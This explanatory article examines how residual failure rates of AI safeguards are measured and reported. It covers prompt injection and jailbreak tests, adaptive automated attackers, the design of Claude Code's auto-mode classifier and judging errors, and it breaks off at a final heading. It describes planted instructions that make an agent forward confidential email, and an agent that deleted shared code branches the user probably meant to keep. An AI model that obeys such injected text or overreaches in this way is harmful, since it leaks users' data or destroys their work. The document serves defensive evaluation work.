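# Residual failure rates of AI safety controls: how they are measured, published and read

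## What is a residual failure rate?

A safety control, or safeguard, is anything a developer adds to an AI system or trains into it to stop harmful actions or outputs, such as a filter, a classifier or refusal training. Most controls fail some of the time. The residual failure rate is the share of attacks or dangerous actions that still succeed with the control in place. If 20 of 1,000 attacks get through a filter, its residual failure rate in that test is 2%.

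The residual failure rate has become more important as companies deploy AI agents, which are programs that read their surroundings and act on a user's behalf. An agent that fails can do more harm than a chatbot that produces bad text, because it can delete a database or send private mail to a stranger.

### Two examples of a control

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on its user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve such steps one by one. People tired of clicking and approved nearly everything, so Anthropic built auto mode, which hands the approvals to a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories (here "allow" and "block"). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Reading files and editing inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Almost everything else, including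 shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but none of the agent's commentary, because persuasive commentary could sway it. A quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026.

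Many of the actions that auto mode has to stop involve no attacker. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a codebase), and it started deleting the ones on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The definition above therefore covers dangerous actions as well as attacks.

Training is a different kind of control, one that nobody can switch off because it is part of the model. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. It does this by reinforcement learning, putting such instructions into simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release), Anthropic gives attack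 success rates "without safeguards". Those rates already include the effect of the training, so they too are residual failure rates, for the trained model alone.

### The attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make the system serve the attacker instead of the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to go through recent emails and draft replies. One email contains an instruction, invisible to the user, to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the agent obeys.

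In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something its safeguards should refuse. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

Official usage is a little wider. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary of these terms published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. This includes both "direct" injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, and "indirect" injection, where the instruction arrives in a document or web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both under one heading but gives separate results for each. Below, prompt injection means the indirect kind unless stated otherwise.

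An attack class is the set of all attacks that exploit the same weakness, including those nobody has invented yet. Prompt injection attacks, for example, all exploit the way a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Any test covers only a sample of the class, and a low failure rate on that sample is evidence about untested attacks only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones.

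A surface is the setting in which a system meets attacks: a browser, a coding tool, a connected mailbox.

### The rates and how they convert

Four rates turn up again and again, and they differ in what goes above and below the line.

| Rate | Counts | Divided by | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacks that succeed | attacks tried | 1 − robustness score |
| Robustness score | attacks resisted | attacks tried | 1 − ASR |
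| Miss rate (false negative rate) | dangerous items let through | all dangerous items | 1 − detection rate, also called recall |
| False positive rate | harmless items blocked | all harmless items | none of the above |

Subtracting a robustness score from 100% gives the attack success rate, but the two figures can leave very different impressions. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has a robustness of 96.23% against indirect prompt injection, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the attack success rate, 3.77%. The later GPT-6 Astra's robustness is 99.79%, less than four points higher, but its attack success rate of 0.21% is about one eighteenth of Sol's. Some robustness scores run from 0 to 1, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where a score of 0.910 corresponds to an attack success rate of 9%.

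A miss rate equals an attack success rate only when the detector is the sole obstacle, which it usually isn't. If a model obeys 10% of planted instructions, and a filter that checks its actions misses 20% of the resulting harmful ones, the attack success rate for the whole system is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The filter's vendor could truthfully quote 20% while the product's developer truthfully quotes 2%. This calculation requires the filter's miss rate on the attacks that got past the model. A miss rate measured on easier attacks would make the product look safer than it is.

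The false positive rate must be counted separately because its denominator is harmless items. It should still be reported with the miss rate, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Anthropic designed the two stages of auto mode around this tradeoff. The quick stage misses few dangerous actions but blocks too many harmless ones. The slow stage clears most of those false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

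Neither the miss rate nor the false positive rate gives the share of ordinary use that goes wrong. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a control with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate lets two dangerous actions through and blocks the other eight, along with about a hundred harmless ones. A user would see that more than 90% of the blocks are mistaken and that the dangerous actions let through make up 0.02% of all actions.

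### Ten scenarios, ten tries each

Testers usually let an attacker make more than one attempt at each test scenario, so there are two ways to count failures. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose a test has ten scenarios, such as office tasks that each contain a planted instruction, and the attacker gets ten tries at each scenario. Six of the hundred tries succeed.

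Suppose there are 100 attempts across 10 scenarios, and six attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 6% regardless of which scenarios the successes fall in. The scenario-level rate is 10% if all six fall in the same scenario and 60% if they fall in six different scenarios.

The two products differ in security, even though an attacker with only one try at a random scenario has the same 6% chance against both. One has a single serious weakness, which the developer can study and perhaps fix, and it withstood every attack in the other nine tasks. The other can fail in most of its tasks if the attacker keeps trying.

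Readers cannot calculate the scenario-level rate from the 6% alone, because scenarios differ in difficulty. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, but it assumes that every try has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. With *p* at 6% and *k* at ten, it gives about 46%, which matches neither version of the test.

Robustness scores can also be calculated per attempt or per scenario. In its tests with repeated jailbreak attempts, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so the score is one minus the scenario-level failure rate. In the invented test, this method gives 90% in one case and 40% in the other, while averaging over attempts gives 94% in both.

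### What has to come with a rate

The Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often make the same mistake as calling a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. They also point out that the name is misleading, because many published "attack" success rates count the attacker's goals, and a goal counts as met if any of many attempts worked. A reader needs eight facts to know what a rate measures.

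- What counted as a failure? A tester might count any harmful step, or only a completed theft of data. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and answering it breaks no reasonable reading of the providers' rules.
- Out of what? This means attempts or scenarios, and also how the tester chose them. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not describe average traffic. Anthropic attaches a similar warning to a miss rate that it obtained on synthetic attacks.
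- Against which attacker? A static test set is a list of attacks that somebody wrote before trying the system. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. Skill matters too: OpenAI reports that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of a group of scenarios, against 13% for human testers.
- With how many tries? In the Claude Opus 5 system card the attacker has 200 tries per scenario in the coding test and ten in the browser test, so the scenario-level rates from the two do not compare.
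- On which surface? VentureBeat picked out an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment and gave way to 17.8% of single attempts when operating a graphical screen.
- With which safeguards on? OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the classifiers that protect the product. Such a rate will normally overstate what an attacker achieves against the product.
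- On which version? Developers change models and filters constantly, sometimes because of the test itself. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) an early variant, with its outer biological classifiers disabled, rarely refused one set of risky biology requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated variant refused them all.
- Who or what judged the result? It may be a person, a program that checks whether the forbidden action took place, or another language model reading the transcript.

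The judge's errors deserve more attention because they can change the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for tests that score a single response to each request. On average, the measured rate equals the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus the share of responses that are not successes times the fraction of those that the judge wrongly marks as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The first system's measured rate is 46% because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly adds, and the second's is 60% because it wrongly adds more than it misses.

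A judge's mistakes distort low failure rates the most. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless cases. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded failures will be the judge's mistakes. A judge that overlooks real failures can also make the control look better than it is.

Developers can supply most of the list in a paragraph. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode in 2026 and names the outside tester (Trajectory Labs), the number of scenarios (72), the number of tries at each (ten), the product versions and permission settings, the kinds of harm that counted, and the older model the attacks had been tuned against. It also says that the tester used its own browser connection, so the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions played no part. It does not say how the tester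 decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

### Who reads these figures

Buyers use residual failure rates to decide whether to deploy an agent, on which surfaces, and which approvals to leave to humans. Anthropic says it publishes the rates partly to help customers make informed deployment decisions. The same rate can justify opposite choices for different users. Anthropic acknowledges that a user who has been skipping every permission check gains a lot from auto mode's imperfect classifier, while a user who reads each request carefully may be worse off after switching to it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

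Developers use these rates to decide what to fix, how strict to make a filter, and whether a model is fit for release. The rates also help them decide when a test is no longer useful. Anthropic has retired one prompt injection benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, so the scores barely distinguished one release from the next.

To judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, a regulator needs figures that mean the same thing at different companies. Government bodies have so far worked on shared tests and terms. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped to build the benchmark that Anthropic now uses in place of the retired one, and Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST glossary partly for people who govern AI systems. NIST recommends no acceptable level of risk because it considers this too dependent on the application,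 so a published rate has no official pass mark.

Researchers use residual failure rates to compare a new defence with an old one, or a new attack with an old one. This use depends most on the eight facts. Researchers also do a lot of testing that needs no rate. Red teaming, the organised search for a system's flaws, often aims only to find out whether some failure is possible, and one recorded case is enough to show that it is.

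## How much do the test's design choices change the rate?

A tester can raise or lower a failure rate by a factor of ten or more without changing the control. Four choices account for most of the difference: the denominator, the number of tries, the attacker and the judge.

### The denominator

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. With no extra safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. The roughly 45 successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports the failure rate both ways, as 0.56% of attempts and as the 32.5% of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

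| Model (reasoning on) | Successful tries, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful tries, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Probes are detectors that inspect whatever the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. For Mythos 5, whether the probes appear to help depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. With probes on, slightly fewer attempts succeeded (about 33 instead of 36), but they broke 11 scenarios instead of 8. The probes are unlikely to have made three scenarios less safe, because with so few successes, chance strongly affects how they are spread across scenarios.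 Still, a developer who published only one of the rates could present the same probes as a small improvement or a small setback.

The measured progress between models also depends on whether the test counts attempts or scenarios. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attempt-level rate fell by 92%, while the number of broken scenarios fell by 43%.

The rate also depends on whether the denominator is all attempts or only those submitted for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of prompt injection, a three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack to the judges, and they submitted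 only about 68,000. Dividing the same successes by submissions gives 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which seems right, since failed attempts should count even if they weren't submitted.

The gap between the best and worst models also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13, a difference of less than threefold.

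In jailbreak tests, the rate also depends on how empty responses are counted. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. His strongest attack succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 returned empty responses much more often. Excluding empty responses raises the rates to 10.1% and 9.7%, which removes most of Fable 5's advantage.

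A buyer who wants to know how often harmful text gets out should count empty responses in the denominator, because they harm nobody. Excluding them is better for judging how well the model resists attacks when it does respond. It also points to a possible drawback, since a model that often returns nothing may do the same to legitimate users. The choice made little difference with a simpler attack, a single persuasive rewording of the request. Excluding empty responses there raised the rates from 3.0% and 0.4% to 3.1% and 0.7%.

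### The number of tries

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1% chance per try becomes 14% after 15 tries and 87% after 200.

Measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic reports results for several models on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, its replacement for the one it retired. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Competition participants wrote the attacks, and the benchmark's builders kept ones that worked across many models. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions.

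| Model | Measured, 1 try | Formula's prediction, 15 tries | Measured, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

For Sol the prediction is almost twice the measured rate. (Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't flatter Claude.)

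The formula goes wrong because it gives every scenario the same *p*, when some scenarios are easy to break and others are nearly immune. A second success in an easy scenario adds nothing to the count of broken scenarios, and extra tries at a nearly immune one mostly fail. Suppose each try has a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Then about 3.1% of single tries succeed, and 15 tries per scenario break about 20% of the scenarios. Both results are very close to Sol's measured figures, although the real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly into two groups.

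The formula also gave too high a figure in the coding test. With *p* at 0.56% and 200 tries per scenario, it predicts 27 broken scenarios out of 40, but Shade broke 13. As long as the tries within each scenario are independent, putting the average *p* into the formula can overstate the share of scenarios that break but cannot understate it.

When an attacker learns from failures, later tries are better than earlier ones. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a fixed number of queries to a target. In one arm the model wrote independent attacks, and in the other it saw each result before writing the next attack. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it saw the results, especially when the number was large.

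Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better formula for independent tries. They give each harmful request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When the number of tries *N* is large, the share of requests that an attacker has broken is approximately

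1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets does not change with *N*. What matters is the exponent. If α is 0.4, then after ten times as many tries about 40% of the requests that had held out will still be holding out. Under the simple formula almost none would be.

A tester can estimate α from a modest number of tries and extrapolate to more. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. They stress that α and β describe one combination of requests, attack, target and judge, so a different set of requests needs a new estimate.

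Extrapolating from a couple of published rates is riskier. A Beta distribution with α at about 0.15 and β at about 4.6 fits Sol's two figures just as well as the invented mix above, but at 200 tries it gives a rate of about 43%, while the mix gives 22%. The simple formula gives more than 99%. A buyer who expects persistent attackers therefore needs a rate measured at a high number of tries.

Comparisons between attacks or models can also change with the number of tries. When Feng and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse with one try did better by the fifteenth. On the prompt injection benchmark, Sol fails roughly 15 times as often as Opus 5 on a single try and ten times as often after 15 tries.

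The number of tries a real attacker gets depends on the attack surface. Someone who emails malicious instructions to a single company may get a handful of tries before anybody notices. An instruction on a public web page, as Anthropic points out, can reach every agent that reads the page. Each visit therefore gives the attacker another try without extra work.

A steady rate of successful attacks doesn't show the share of scenarios in which a model can be broken. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that participants in the competition kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. But they could have been breaking the same scenarios repeatedly. After about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, no attack had succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

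### The attacker

A static test set is inexpensive, and anyone can rerun it on a new model and compare the results. But its attacks stay the same while models and real attackers change. Wallace and colleagues note that models trained on a limited collection of attacks can learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests have to keep changing because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks could defeat defences whose reported attack success rates were close to zero.

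OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attacks can change the rate for a single model. Wallace and colleagues first replayed attacks that people had written for the Dziemian competition, and none succeeded. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a human check found that the grader was wrong. They then ran GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, on the same kind of scenario, and just under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

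The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks that they had kept out of its training, including the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. Its robustness scores ranged from just over 50% to 89%, meaning failure rates of 11% to nearly 50%. Some of those failures are noise, since errors in the labels and grading keep any model from a perfect score on some of the sets. Even so, a reader could cite this paper to support a GPT-5.6 failure rate of 0%, 4% or 40%.

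OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, by self-play alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original task. In use, GPT-Red tries an attack on the target, observes what the target does, and revises the attack. In OpenAI's comparison, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for human testers. The comparison used a replica of the competition's scenarios, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target.

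Part of that gap comes from access to the target. When Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red, which was trained for this task, did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

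A failure rate is also harder to interpret when the attacker in the test helped to train the model. OpenAI reports that just 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The figure is therefore good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, and weaker evidence about attackers that use different methods. The tests on attacks and tasks kept out of training are more informative about those attackers, and the failure rates in those tests are much higher.

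Franco's jailbreak tests compared static and adaptive attacks. The static attacks, which disguised each request with fixed templates and encodings, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The best adaptive attack, in which one model repeatedly rewrote its prompts based on the target's replies, had success rates of 8.5% and 5.0%, respectively. Taken at face value, these rates make the adaptive attack 50 times as successful as the static ones against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as successful against Fable 5.

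The published rates considerably exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive attacks because they count attempts differently. Franco applied six static disguises to every request and counted each as an attempt, whereas one adaptive "attempt" was an entire search that could send many prompts. A fairer comparison uses the share of requests that each attack broke. For the static attacks, that share was at most 1.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, assuming every success fell on a different request. By this measure, the adaptive attack was still at least eight times as successful against Opus 4.8 and 23 times as successful against Fable 5.

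A static test can also give a higher rate than a live one. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of these, compared with 8.5% of live attempts, and Opus 4.5 on 2.5%, compared with 0.5%. The replay rates were higher because the replay set excluded attacks that had failed on every model, which the live rates include.

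The measured rate also depends heavily on which models the attacks in a static set were collected from. The replay set had 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore have a failure rate of zero on a large test built only from attacks that worked on weak models.

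The settings of a single attack method can change the rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 36 variants of one jailbreak method on the small open model Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests, about five times the average across all variants. For every request, at least one variant succeeded. The 81% figure therefore greatly overstates the success rate of a typical variant and understates that of an attacker willing to try all 36.

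Some tests fall between static and adaptive. In the Opus 5 coding test, Anthropic used a Gray Swan tool that had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, some of the improvement from 7.03% to 0.56% may be due to the attacker having practised on Opus 4.8 but not on Opus 5.

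Developers reply that most real attackers can't mount attacks as strong as those in these tests. Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker "deliberately permissive". The test attacker prepares for the exact scenarios and gets many tries at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each repeated attempt. Wallace and colleagues say their test of GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios inflates success rates because it leaves out the safeguards around the model. Dziemian and colleagues call their own rates an upper bound. Their participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

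This is a good reason not to read 13 broken scenarios out of 40 as a forecast that a third of a company's coding tasks will go wrong. It is less convincing for products that anyone can buy, because an attacker can subscribe to a popular coding tool or browser agent and rehearse on a private account without the eventual victim seeing it. OpenAI tried something close to this with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then achieved all three of its goals against the live one. It had a description of the system and a closely matching simulation, which an outsider might lack.

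"Upper bound" is also too strong. The competition limited participants to a single turn, so its results don't cover attacks that unfold over a longer exchange. A better attacker can also exceed a bound set by weaker ones, as GPT-Red did with 84% against the human testers' 13%. Permissive access raises the measured rate and a mediocre attacker lowers it, and readers can't tell from a published rate which effect is larger.

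### The judge

Deciding whether an attack worked is surprisingly hard for jailbreaks. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran one jailbreak method on 50 harmful requests and had three language models, given the same instructions, judge whether each response complied. The measured success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma.

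The experiment exaggerates how much the choice of judge alone changes the rate, because each judging model also guided the attack. The three rates therefore come from separate runs that produced different responses. The judges were small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and so was the target. A larger judge may well be more consistent.

Still, the low rates probably come from judges missing successful attacks. Davis and colleagues also gave the judges 596 responses that people had already labelled, 270 of them real successes. Qwen recognised about four of the 270, so it would report a low success rate for almost any attack. Gemma recognised 158, but it also wrongly flagged 59 of the other 326 as successes.

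However, Gemma's error rates on the labelled responses cannot explain the 88% it reported. A judge that recognises 59% of real successes and wrongly flags 18% of the rest should, on average, report a rate of no more than 59%, even if every attack succeeds. Gemma must therefore have had different error rates on the responses from the attack. The attack was probably partly responsible, because it searched for responses that Gemma would accept and would have found some that Gemma accepted by mistake. A tester therefore cannot safely use a judge's accuracy on one set of responses to correct its results on another.

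Simpler judges also make errors. One common method counts every response as a successful jailbreak unless it starts with a stock refusal phrase. Davis and colleagues gave it 34 incoherent responses, and it counted all 34 as successes.

Franco's study isolates the judge's effect on the rate better because the responses stay fixed. He sent every apparent success to a panel of five large models from five vendors and counted it as a jailbreak when at least four agreed. He also reports what the rates would have been under other judging rules. The rates cover two kinds of attack, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

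| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8's rate falls by a factor of more than seven from the top row to the bottom, with not a word of its output changed. The ranking changes too. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models under the two most lenient rules, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest under the other three. Fable 5 comes out best under all of them, so that part of the ranking does not depend on how strict the panel is. (The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a separate flaw, which is that Franco tested it later and with a newer attacking model.)

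The result in the bottom row, where all five judges must agree, depends largely on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It confirmed only 20% of the responses that reached the panel, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%. The panel saw only the responses that a separate scoring model had marked as apparent successes during the attacks, so any successes that model missed count as failed attacks in every row.

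Franco also read a sample of the Fable 5.1 responses that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning, then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A human or automated judge that reads only the first lines would get these wrong.

Prompt injection is easier to judge because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in 39 of their 41 scenarios. In most of them, an attack also had to reach a pass mark from a language model, which scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user. The organisers based the pass mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

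This second requirement lowers the rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those it also met the other criteria, which gives the published 8.5%. Concealment matters for measuring how often a user would be hijacked without noticing. But for a company worried about an agent sending its files to a stranger, 16% is the more relevant figure, because the files are leaked whether or not the agent conceals it.

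## How certain is a measured rate, and what does zero failures show?

Even when a tester has fixed the denominator, the number of tries, the attacker and the judge, a second run of the same test will usually give a slightly different rate. This is because chance affects which attacks the tester picks and how many of them work. The resulting difference between the measured rate and the true rate is called sampling error.

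### Sampling error

Suppose a filter lets through exactly 5% of a certain kind of attack, and a tester picks 100 such attacks at random. The number that get through, *X*, follows the binomial distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *p* is the true failure rate, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attacks out of *n*. Five successes is the most likely result, but it occurs in only 18% of tests. About 4% of tests have one success or none, and about 3% have ten or more. Two careful testers could therefore report 1% and 10% for the same filter, though both results would be unlikely.

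The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.2 percentage points here. Halving it takes four times as many attacks.

A tester knows only the number of failures observed and has to infer the true failure rate from it. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates compatible with that number. The 95% describes the method, which produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

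### Three ways to calculate the interval

The textbook interval takes the measured rate *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

This formula treats the scatter as a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve with 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the middle. The approximation is good for large tests with middling rates but inaccurate near zero, where the failure rate of a safety control should be. Counts near zero have a lopsided distribution because they can't go below zero. The formula also estimates the standard error from the measured rate, so a test with no failures has a standard error of zero. If the true rate is 1% and the tester makes 100 independent tries, the chance of seeing no failures is 37%. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, so it misses the true rate in more than a third of such tests, when it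 should miss in one out of twenty.

The Wilson interval fixes this by working out the standard error separately for each candidate true rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or more. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this guarantee often makes it wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is usually a little narrower and contains the true rate close to 95%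 of the time on average, although it falls below 95% for some true rates.

The table applies all three methods to results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on.

| Broken scenarios | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 14 (computer use, no extra safeguards) | −6.3% to 20.6% | 1.3% to 31.5% | 0.2% to 33.9% |
| 11 of 129 (browser, no extra safeguards) | 3.7% to 13.3% | 4.8% to 14.6% | 4.3% to 14.7% |
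| 0 of 129 (browser, auto mode) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% | 0% to 2.8% |

In the first row, the normal approximation includes negative failure rates, which are impossible. One of the 14 scenarios was broken, a measured rate of 7%, but under the exact interval the true rate for scenarios of that kind could be anywhere from about one in 550 to one in three. In the second row the three methods nearly agree, so the choice between them matters mostly when the test is small or the failures are few.

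### No failures

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit has a simple approximation. As with repeated tries, the chance of no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and establishing a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 failure-free trials.

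In Anthropic's browser test the attacker had ten tries at each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The rule of three gives 3/129, or about 2.3%. So roughly one scenario in 43 of that kind could still break within ten tries. (The exact interval in the table ends at 2.8% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the full 5% on the upper side.)

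Ten tries at one scenario are usually less informative than one try at each of ten scenarios. Dividing by the 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, treats them as equally informative.

Zeros for several models can't simply be added together. With auto mode on, Anthropic recorded no successful attempts against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, with reasoning on or off where it tested both, but all five of these results came from the same 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 also had auto mode on, and one attempt succeeded against it in each of its two configurations.

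The zero is much stronger evidence that auto mode helps than that it never fails. The attacker succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 without safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop that large, even if the true rate with auto mode is 2%.

### Repeated tries at one scenario

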